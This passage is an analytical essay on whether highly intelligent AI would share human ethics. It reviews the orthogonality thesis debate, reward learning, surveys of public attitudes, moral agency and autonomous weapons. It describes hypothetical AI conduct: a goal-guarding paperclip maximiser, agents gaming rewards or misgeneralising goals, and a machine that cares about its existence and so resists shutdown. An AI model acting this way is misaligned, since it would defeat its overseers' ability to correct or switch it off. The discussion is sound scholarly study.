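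In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) considers a more scientific version of Aaronson's idea, from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton cites evidence about the mental deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a system that developed high general intelligence would normally develop moral sensitivity too, and nobody could easily remove that sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

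Dung replies that this confuses knowing what is right with caring about it. He grants that a superintelligence might give the best answers in the world to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, this ability gives it no reason to change that goal, because changing it would normally mean fewer paperclips. In a short summary of the paper under the same title, he gives the example of someone whose goal is for her football team to win. She has a reason not to let that goal change, since she might end up playing for the other side.

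But people change their goals after thinking about them, and Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, as hunger strikers come close to revising their drive for food. He also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, which may not be true of humans. That is a better answer, but it makes his case depend on how engineers build AI.

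Dung's distinction defeats the claim that moral knowledge must produce moral conduct. It is a much weaker objection to Railton, who, as Dung acknowledges, does not claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral. If the learning that produces general ability also tends to produce concern for others, most superintelligent systems might turn out to be moral, even though an immoral one remains possible.

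### What if there are moral truths?

Some philosophers would object to the thesis on more general grounds. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anybody thinks. For example, "torturing children for fun is wrong" would stay true even if everyone came to approve of it. Moral internalism is the view that moral judgement and motivation necessarily go together. In the strong version that Dung discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something thereby has a reason or a motive to do it. Externalists think that a person can sincerely make such a judgement and have no motivation to act on it.

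Suppose moral realism and strong internalism are both true, and moral truths are knowable. A superintelligence would surely learn them, as it would learn the truths of physics. It would then judge that it ought not to turn people into paperclips, and would therefore be motivated not to.

Each premise has respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. They divided more evenly on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% for externalism. But the argument depends on both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

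Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. They think that moral judgement motivates psychologically normal people, or practically rational people, and that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A superintelligence might be neither normal nor rational in the relevant sense, and a stronger motive might outweigh its moral motive.

Dung nevertheless grants the strong version and argues that it still offers no protection. His example is an amoralist, someone who understands moral theory and gives other people good advice but has no motivation to follow it herself. Some psychopaths may be like this. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such people exist, but they say that an amoralist who announces "I ought to keep my promise" is not making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she uses "ought" to report what other people call obligatory. Internalism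 is a rule about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how anyone will behave. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist could only conclude that it had not been making moral judgements.

A moral realist can still reply that someone who uses moral words without grasping why they matter has failed to understand something, and that a superintelligence by definition understands everything that humans understand. Dung answers that the amoralist lacks the motive to act morally, and that this has nothing to do with her intelligence. They disagree about whether fully understanding a moral truth includes being motivated by it, which philosophers were debating long before computers existed. It would be unwise to rely on either answer for protection.

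### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the fear of superintelligence. They reconstruct the usual argument from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

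According to Müller and Cannon, the two premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape control, a superintelligence would need general intelligence, the kind people have but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If so, combining the premises does not make a valid argument.

They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, a machine with far more of it than people have should be able to do what people do, which is reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. For example, a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that she was wasting her life.

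Suppose instead that the intelligence in question is instrumental. Programs already play the board game Go at a superhuman level, but they threaten nobody because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Only a machine that thinks like the general could take over the world. But they argue that a machine able to reconsider its problem in this way should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason for its thinking to stop short of that.

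Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. But then they could hardly claim that human extinction would be bad, except by their own standards. Or they could say that the machine might see what is right but have no motive to do it, which is in effect Dung's position. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible, but say that it needs its own defence and that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

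The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise people could do something it could not. But he argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would nearly always keep its current goal.

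There are exceptions, because adopting a new goal may sometimes be the best way for a machine to serve its current one. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds. The stronger AI offers instead to create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine will adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. The machine would agree at once, because that would lead to more paperclips.

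Häggström addresses the thoughts that the Go program supposedly cannot reach by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe that it is. It can also consider the statement that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone would not affect the number of wins, then the statement is false and a superintelligence will not believe it.

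I think Häggström has the stronger argument. The general in Müller and Cannon's own example supports his view, because everything she reconsiders, including whether to fight at all, serves the fixed goal of winning the war. A machine could plan as widely as she does and still have no independent standard for judging its goal.

Häggström assumes that the machine has a clear and stable final goal. He suggests that people change their goals partly because they do not know what their final goals are, if they have any. AI systems might be in a similar position. Aaronson points out that ChatGPT's goal could be described as being helpful and friendly, or as predicting the next word accurately. A future system with several vague goals might revise them much as people do, and nobody could be sure that the changes would be for the better.

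Häggström also admits that his argument would fail if moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but gives this some probability, which reduces the risk without removing it.

Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for people. Suppose the moral truth were that one should create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so the machine might replace us with something happier. Häggström recounts a compromise Bostrom once proposed, in which humanity would keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, and let the rest of the accessible universe be converted into pleasure. Someone who fears that machines will lack human ethics and someone who fears for human survival may therefore want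 different things from a machine.

### From "could" to "will"

People often draw stronger conclusions from the orthogonality thesis than it supports. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, separates three claims that tend to get mixed up. The weakest is that a highly intelligent AI with harmful goals is possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of such an AI. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice, so a superintelligence is nearly certain to have goals that humans could not live with.

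Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the claim about possibility. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence whatever goal one likes would be easy. Armstrong tells AI designers to take it mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals, and that they will have to work on the goals separately.

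The word "orthogonal" may cause some of the confusion, since many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". When the essay's author asked readers what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 chose an answer in which intelligence and goals are unrelated or extremely weakly related. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both samples are tiny, and some of the 14 may have meant only that intelligence and goals don't logically imply each other.

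Developers do not choose an AI's goal at random, but some people argue from the weakest claim to the boldest by imagining that they do. Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human life, so a random choice would almost certainly be fatal. But developers choose designs for a purpose, as architects do. Houses without doors are rare, even though there are endless ways to design one, because clients want to be able to enter their houses.

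The essay gives other reasons why intelligence and decent goals might go together. The easiest route to superintelligence might be to copy a human brain, which would bring human motives with it. Predicting social behaviour well might require some genuine sense of social responsibility. Or developers might build AI as a collection of limited services, with no overall goal that could go wrong. The author does not say how likely any of these is, and the thesis does not help in estimating it.

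Moving from the claim that machines could lack human ethics to the claim that they will therefore requires another premise about how developers make AI systems. That premise might be that the training that makes a system highly capable leaves its final goals open, and that developers' attempts to give it good ones will often fail in ways that matter. Combined with the thesis, this premise implies that a machine without human ethics is likely, not just possible.

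Dung offers evidence for the claim about training. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a numerical reward, and the system adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. They can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, sensible or not. Some video game programs have learned to go round in circles indefinitely, and very skilfully, because it earned them points. Developers also use reinforcement learning on commercial language models, after initial training on text. In Dung's view, the reward in effect sets the system's final goal, so the goal is independent of the skill.

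A system can learn a goal that differs from its reward. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to go to the place where the coin used to be. This makes it even harder for developers to know what goal they have given a system, since they cannot find out simply by inspecting its design.

A simple reward may be enough to produce a brilliant game player, but Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could produce a system that handles the full range of complex real-world tasks. If only certain rewards can, high intelligence would limit a system's possible goals after all. If developers trained a system in some other way, its final goal would also be harder to identify.

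The other half of the extra premise is that attempts to instil good goals will often fail in ways that matter. This half is more important, and no argument about the nature of intelligence can establish it, because it depends on how good developers are at alignment, how carefully they check their work, and how much time competition leaves them. Someone could accept Bostrom's whole argument about orthogonality and still expect the first superintelligence to be kind, because its developers had worked to make it so.

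### What people expect of an intelligent machine

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) asked whether ordinary people expect an AI system to become more moral as it becomes more intelligent. They ran nine studies and preregistered all of them, recording their plans before collecting data. They report 3,895 participants in total, although the samples they list add up to 3,913.

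In all four pilot studies, participants read only about AI, and they expected more intelligent AI to be more moral. Some read experts' optimistic or pessimistic accounts of how intelligent AI would become, and others read about a particular system that was either good or bad at a task in vaccine research. In the last two pilots, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly raised either its intelligence or its morality.

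The five main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In some, participants read that experts had found that Tom or OmegaAI had either very high or very low intelligence. In others, the character started with very low intelligence and suddenly leapt to a superhuman level, OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning and Tom through a pill.

A person who rates a clever machine as more "moral" may mean only that it knows more about morality. So from Study 2a onwards, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgements) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

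The table gives two measures of effect size. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's ratings explained by the difference in intelligence, excluding variation due to the other factors in the design. Cohen's *d* measures the size of a change in units of standard deviation, which describes how widely the answers spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Effect of higher intelligence |
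|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | High or low intelligence (or morality) | Morality: partial eta squared 0.11 |
| 1b | 739 | Leap in intelligence (or morality) | Morality: rise 0.89 points larger for the AI than for the man, on a 7-point scale |
| 2a | 353 | High or low ability to achieve goals | Competence: partial eta squared 0.50; motivation: 0.16 |
| 2b | 362 | Leap in ability to achieve goals | Motivation: *d* = 1.07 for the AI, 0.56 for the man |
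| 3 | 365 | Leap in ability, with a direct question about what it would change | Competence: *d* = 1.25 for both; motivation: 0.92 for the AI, 0.89 for the man |

People expected intelligence to improve moral competence most, which is reasonable, since working out what will hurt someone takes some intelligence. But they also expected it to improve moral motivation considerably, and in Study 2b this effect was stronger for the machine than for the man. Participants expected a more intelligent machine to care more about others even though they had just read that intelligence meant only being good at achieving one's goals.

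The effects are large partly because most of the main studies compared very low intelligence with very high, and a machine that cannot understand harm can hardly try to avoid it. The step from human-level to superhuman intelligence might make much less difference. However, the AI in the last two pilots started at the level of current models, and people still expected it to become more moral. All the main studies used British volunteers from an online panel, who answered questions about invented characters. Other researchers have found that people judge humans with artificially boosted intelligence to be less moral, so the pattern may not extend to every kind of enhanced mind.

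The participants were not necessarily wrong to make this inference, which Myers and Everett call a "moral illusion". They were saying what they expected, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. More capable AI systems currently do tend to agree better with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to the effort developers put into safety training, and say that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. If so, people have noticed a real pattern but may be attributing it to the wrong cause.

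These results seem to clash with the polls in which most Americans worry about AI. Part of the explanation is that people can trust a machine more and fear it more at the same time. In Study 3, participants expected the leap in intelligence to make the AI more trustworthy (*d* = 0.78) and also more dangerous (*d* = 0.46). In Study 2b, however, the leap made the AI seem very slightly less dangerous. People also rated the AI below the man in both moral competence and moral motivation in Study 2a, so someone can think that greater intelligence would make an AI more ethical and still prefer to leave the decision to the man.

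Myers and Everett think AI behaves well because of safety work, and they worry that people who expect intelligence to make AI safe will see less need for that work. They did not test whether this happens, and American polls show little sign of it so far, since far more people want AI development to slow down or stop than to continue as it is.

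## Does ethical judgement require feelings, a body or a human upbringing?

Several philosophers think a machine could answer every moral question correctly without ever making an ethical judgement. In their view, it would lack something that people have, such as a human life, feelings, a skill that nobody can write down as rules, or the ability to act for moral reasons.

A machine can give good answers without ethical grounding, as the calculator does when it splits a restaurant bill. If a computer program would give every offender the same sentence as a judge would, an objection to the program has to be about the value of its decisions or who is responsible for them, rather than about safety.

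### A human life

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. It understood nothing, but some users confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought that similar programs might one day treat patients. This horrified Weizenbaum. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued roughly as follows:

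1. Some decisions about people, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, call for wisdom.
2. That wisdom comes from living a human life, with a body, a childhood and ties to other people.
3. Computers do not live human lives.
4. People should therefore not give those decisions to computers.

Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. His objection is therefore mostly about the decision's value. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) makes the related complaint that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a flawed understanding of ethics. This has some merit. A widow's advice about grief carries more weight than the same words from a nineteen-year-old stranger, partly because she has grieved.

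The second premise is the doubtful one if the argument is meant to show that computers will decide badly. People learn a great deal about lives they have not led. A judge who has never been poor can learn from defendants, colleagues and novels what an unpayable fine does to a family. ELIZA had no access to such accounts, but a large language model learns from an enormous number of them. Text leaves some things out, since people rarely write down what everyone around them can see, and a model may make mistakes about those things. Such mistakes would come from missing information rather than the lack of a childhood, and developers can look for that information and partly supply it.

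A human upbringing is no guarantee of wisdom either. Every cruel judge in history had one.

### Feelings

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie would give to charity, defend vulnerable people, and sometimes insult or betray them, just as people do. It would feel no pain, empathy, guilt or joy while doing so. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble such creatures in some of their tasks, such as choosing whom to hire, and that neither algorithms nor zombies can be moral agents. Her central argument is about sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain:

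1. A moral agent must understand what it means to hurt or help someone.
2. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

In Véliz's example, a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. A person might offer because she knows how it feels when her arms ache. The robot has no such knowledge and no desire to relieve anyone, so the shopper's aching arms only trigger an instruction and do not give it a reason to help. What people call its values would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

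The second premise need not exclude people who have led sheltered lives. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still learn that it is terrible for others and take care not to cause it. They are not a counterexample, because they have other unpleasant feelings to reason from, but they suggest that people can learn much of what they need to know about pain from others.

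Véliz admits that she cannot prove the third premise. She says there isn't enough evidence that either algorithms or rocks feel, and she suspects that feeling may require a body, perhaps a biological one. Her objection would not apply to a machine that did feel.

Some of Véliz's other contrasts between people and algorithms soon became outdated. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because one can only program it. Giving a chatbot a good reason now often changes its answer. Chatbots also refuse some requests, which looks at least a little like the refusal to work that Véliz said no algorithm could manage. She could reply that the reason still does not *matter* to the chatbot. That may be true, but then her case would rest only on the absence of feeling, since the difference in behaviour has largely disappeared.

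Véliz also quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who says that without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing". This is plausible as a claim about caring but false as a claim about behaviour, because a chess program has no feelings and still consistently chooses some moves over others.

In Véliz's thought experiment, a moral zombie behaves exactly as a person would, so its neighbours would be no less safe than if they lived next to that person. She mainly fears that people will escape blame. If an algorithm steers poor people towards expensive, nearly worthless college courses, she wants the victims to hold its designers and owners to account. Locking the machine in a cell would only look like punishment, since it does not value its freedom. She is right about this, but her point would still apply if the algorithm made excellent decisions.

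### The evidence from psychopathy

Psychopaths seem to offer a natural test of whether ethics needs feeling. Véliz describes them as feeling no real remorse, guilt or sympathy, but having normal general intelligence, and some have a higher IQ than most people. They can report what others think is right and wrong, and discuss moral arguments, without any conviction of their own. Some philosophers conclude that psychopaths are not fully responsible for their actions, because they cannot respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

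Psychopaths pose a difficulty for the view that moral agency depends on sentience, because they are sentient. Véliz replies that feeling pleasure and pain is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient, since an agent may also need moral emotions such as compassion and guilt, which require sentience. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, so feeling less pain themselves may make them more indifferent to other people's.

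That is only a correlation. A third trait could cause both the tolerance and the callousness, and the people compared all feel something. Researchers also disagree about what psychopaths lack. On one view, they cannot appreciate moral reasons, which would suggest that judgement requires feeling. On another, they recognise what is right but are not moved by it. In that case, psychopaths are evidence only that people need feeling to *act* well, and someone without feeling could still judge correctly.

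Psychopathy is a poor guide to how machines would behave. A psychopath still has greed, boredom, lust and a temper, but lacks the guilt that would hold them in check. A machine without guilt may have none of them. It might pursue a badly chosen goal without hesitation, which would be just as dangerous, but the danger would come from the goal. Feelings also don't reliably make people kind. A torturer needs to know what pain is like to choose his methods.

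The evidence does lend some support to Dung's view that a machine could discuss ethics well without caring about it, since some humans do.

### Rules

The other two arguments come from a debate about autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without direct human control. Campaigners want to ban them before any army deploys them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, found many of the existing philosophical objections weak and offered two of their own. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the first in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

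1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, people must be able to reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can reduce it to such a list.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has a long history. Aristotle thought generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further. He denies that general principles play any part in moral judgement and thinks it always responds to the particular case.

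Véliz illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical programmer who tells a robot not to make people cry, hoping to stop it from making them suffer. The robot then refuses to vaccinate children. The programmer adds an exception for vaccination, but the robot refuses to tell a patient that her cancer has returned. Each exception fixes only one case, and nobody knows how many more would be needed.

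Danaher mainly criticises the first premise. He argues that programmers need not write down moral principles, because a machine can infer its own from many sample cases. Programmers might also one day copy the workings of a human brain in a computer. He is cautious about both methods, but thinks it unwise to declare in advance what artificial intelligence can never do.

Large language models have made his first suggestion much more persuasive. Nobody has written down all the rules of good English prose, including when a sentence sounds pompous or a joke falls flat, yet models write fluent English. They could not do this if machines could acquire only abilities that are reducible to rules. Models follow rules in the sense that they run on exact arithmetic, but McDowell denied that anyone could state a code of conduct for people to apply mechanically, and billions of numerical connection strengths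 are not such a code. Researchers can also measure how far a model's moral answers agree with people's without first listing the principles those people use.

Purves and colleagues could still claim that moral judgement requires something else that computers lack. They mention consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, but do not commit themselves to any of these. If it is consciousness, they face the same questions as Véliz. Practical wisdom and this kind of adjustment are at least partly abilities, so one would have to test whether computers have them.

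Part of the objection still holds, though. When developers train a model on answers that people approve of, they use approval as a stand-in for being right. The model could learn to give answers that only sound considerate, much as Véliz's robot learned to avoid tears. A programmer who trains a model on examples doesn't have to write the list of rules, but she still has to choose what to reward and can choose badly.

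### Acting for the right reasons

Two soldiers hold their fire when an enemy surrenders. One does so because the man is no longer a threat, and the other because his rifle has jammed. The prisoner survives both times, but only the first soldier deserves any credit. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser base their second objection on this kind of difference:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war should act for the right moral reasons.
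2. Machines cannot act for moral reasons.
3. It is therefore wrong to let machines decide such matters, even if they decide as well as people would.

The short response *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* explains that the argument is explicitly meant to hold even if the weapons one day make moral decisions just as good as a human's.

Purves and colleagues compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who cannot appreciate moral reasons. They think a policy of sending large numbers of such soldiers to war would be much worse than being unable to screen out every one. They accept that other considerations, such as a much better record of sparing civilians, could outweigh this objection.

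People in the line of fire would probably care more about how often a soldier or machine chooses the wrong target than about whether it can appreciate moral reasons. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a human soldier with sound moral judgement chooses a wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees. A machine that has no moral reasons chooses a wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the soldier makes 200 mistakes and the machine makes 50. The soldier's ability to appreciate moral reasons would be hard to offer as a justification to the 150 additional victims or their families. A machine that cannot act for good reasons also cannot act out of hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers a similar argument, which favours autonomous weapons as a way to preserve human life.

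However, the 5% figure describes only the situations in which somebody measured it. Suppose engineers train the weapon to spare anyone who raises his hands. A soldier who understands why one spares people who surrender will also spare a man too badly wounded to lift his arms. The weapon may not, because raised hands and surrender nearly always went together during training. The agent in Bengio and colleagues' example made the same sort of mistake when it went to where the coin used to be.

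How much this matters depends on how often unfamiliar situations arise. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon errs in 5% of familiar situations and 80% of unfamiliar ones, while the soldier errs in 20% of both. If a fraction *q* of the decisions are unfamiliar, the weapon's overall error rate is 5 + 75*q* per cent, which is lower than the soldier's as long as *q* is less than a fifth. A machine with one narrow task in a place its makers know well should stay well below that limit. A weapon in a war is more likely to exceed it, because the enemy will look for situations that confuse the weapon and create them on purpose.

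General-purpose systems have even less protection, because nobody can list in advance the situations they will meet. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements. There is also a risk in using many copies of one system. If one soldier's conscience fails, another may still refuse the order, but identical copies are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

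This is a real argument about safety, and probably the best that the four versions provide, but it no longer requires consciousness. The wounded man is protected if the decision depends on whether he is still fighting, whatever form that takes. A system might track this reliably without feeling anything, and strong feelings might not stop a frightened soldier from getting it wrong. Experiments can test whether a given system tracks it reliably, especially if they include situations that its developers did not foresee.

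### Would people accept a machine's decision?

Most people object to machines making moral decisions, even without a philosophical argument for doing so. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) recruited and paid Americans and Canadians online to judge such decisions. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make the decision.

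In the medical story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military story, a drone has spotted a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad, and either Colonel Jones or a system called CompNet decides to fire a missile.

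| Decision | People recruited | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, and Jason dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, and Jason recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike, successes and failures together | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
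| Surgery, with the decider's success rate stated | 482 | 2.94 | 2.49 |

People preferred the human every time, even when the machine made the same choice with the same good result, so they were not simply predicting that the machine would do worse. The stories about bad outcomes had originally described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which might have biased readers. But when Bigman and Gray retested the story of a failed missile strike without that description, the gap was nearly as large, at 2.77 for the colonel and 1.65 for the machine.

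To find out why, they also asked how capable each decider was of thinking (communicating, planning, reasoning) and feeling (pain, fear, happiness). In the parole study, the human committee scored 3.88 for thinking and 3.70 for feeling, while the computer scored 2.73 and 1.20. A statistical analysis suggested that both differences helped to explain the aversion, but in the study in which Jason recovered, only perceived thinking did.

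Analyses like this cannot prove what causes what, because people who dislike the machine's decision may rate its mental abilities lower. An additional experiment gives better evidence by keeping the decision-maker human and varying how the story describes his mind. Participants found Colonel Jones's decision more acceptable when he was described as good at thinking (3.27 against 2.71) and when he was described as able to feel (3.24 against 2.76). People therefore seem to want both abilities in whoever decides.

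Giving a machine the appearance of feelings did little to make its decision more acceptable. When HealthComp spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions, people rated its capacity to feel at 1.95 instead of 1.14, but the acceptability of its decision rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that people find an emotional machine creepy, which may cancel out the benefit. People may also not have believed that HealthComp had emotions, as 1.95 is still a very low score.

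People were more willing to accept the machine's involvement when a doctor stayed in charge. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 wanted Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp, 32 wanted Dr Jones alone, and 4 wanted HealthComp alone. Machines have improved greatly since 2018, but there is little sign in the Quinnipiac and Rutgers surveys of 2026 that people have become willing to let them decide alone.

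A better record made the biggest difference, but only when people could compare it with the human's. When HealthComp and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of people chose HealthComp. That share was 72% when HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. But when each person read about only one decider, a higher success rate had no detectable effect, even though the text also gave the doctors' average.

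The direct comparison comes close to testing whether people care more about the result or about who decides. Most chose a machine that fails one time in twenty over a doctor who fails one time in four, and 28% preferred the doctor. Some of that 28% may have doubted the figures, but others must think a human decision is worth a considerable risk to a child. The child was hypothetical, and people might choose differently for their own.

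Bigman and Gray studied only moral decisions, so they could not tell whether people object to machines making moral decisions in particular or important decisions in general. They also note that people in other countries, such as Japan, may be more used to robots and less averse to them.

### Safety, responsibility and dignity

The argument from feeling bears mainly on responsibility. A machine that feels nothing cannot deserve punishment, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who that should be when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. He doubts that anyone can fairly be blamed, because the programmers did not choose the target and the commander could not predict what the weapon would do. Véliz thinks that people are always responsible for the tools they make and use. A legislature can adopt her view without waiting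 for a theory of consciousness, by requiring a named person or company to answer for each system. This would give that person or company a strong motive to make the system safe, though it would not guarantee safety.

Weizenbaum's argument and the original form of the argument from moral reasons are about dignity. A prisoner might reasonably want a human being to hear her before she is sentenced to ten years, even if a program would impose the same sentence, but it is hard to say why. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that many people find the idea of machines killing humans grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much to a soldier whether a machine or another soldier kills him. They ask whether the usual concerns also apply to long-range weapons that people guide. If dignity requires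 the killer to see his victim as a person, much ordinary artillery fire violates it too.

Only the arguments about rules and reasons bear directly on safety, and only once they become claims about behaviour. One such claim is that developers will reward a poor substitute for what is right. Another is that a system will fail in situations its training did not prepare it for. Either problem could contribute to a loss of control, regardless of what the machine feels.

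Giving a machine feelings might make it harder to control. Véliz points out that nobody needs an algorithm's permission to modify it or shut it down, because it does not care about its own existence. A machine that did care would have a motive to resist, and people would have a moral reason to hesitate before switching it off.

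## Which moral judgements do humans share, and do AI models share them?

The claim that machines will lack the fundamentals of human ethics assumes that humans have some in common. Humans do seem to share a few principles, such as helping relatives and returning favours, but they disagree about which should take priority when two conflict. Language models can usually tell which acts people approve of, but their answers to harder questions are less reliable and often change when someone rewords the question.

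### Seven kinds of behaviour in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. For example, two neighbours who leave each other's fields alone both end up better off than if they had fought over them. If moral rules exist to secure such gains, every society should approve of the behaviour that secures them. Curry and his colleagues identified seven kinds of such behaviour using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

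They then searched a large archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, a sample designed to represent humanity as widely as possible, including the Mbuti of central Africa, the Highland Scots and the Copper Inuit. They found 3,460 relevant paragraphs and recorded every case in which a paragraph presented one of the seven kinds of behaviour as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 cases, the behaviour was presented as good.

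| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) | Favourable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 218 |
| Helping family | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people. An anthropologist reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk report that they approve of respecting property.

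A low number in the table does not mean that societies reject that value. The anthropologists had mostly gone to study something else, and they tended to record more of the seven values in the societies they wrote most about. Fairness scored lowest partly because a paragraph counted only if it described people dividing something to settle or prevent a dispute, so general praise for sharing did not qualify.

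The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the coding rules made approval easy to find. Coders counted the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. The rules also allowed respect for property to mean only not robbing one's own group, so a people who admired raiding their neighbours would not necessarily have counted as a counterexample. Two of the three coders also co-wrote the study. However, the third did not know the hypothesis, and the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph was relevant, never about whether it was favourable or unfavourable.

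The psychologist Paul Bloom, replying in the same journal, pointed out that the list omits a lot. No culture is morally indifferent to sex, and he doubts that any is indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse. He also expects that people anywhere in the world would condemn someone who walks up to a stranger and punches him in the face. So humans may share more than these seven values, and cooperation may not explain all of them.

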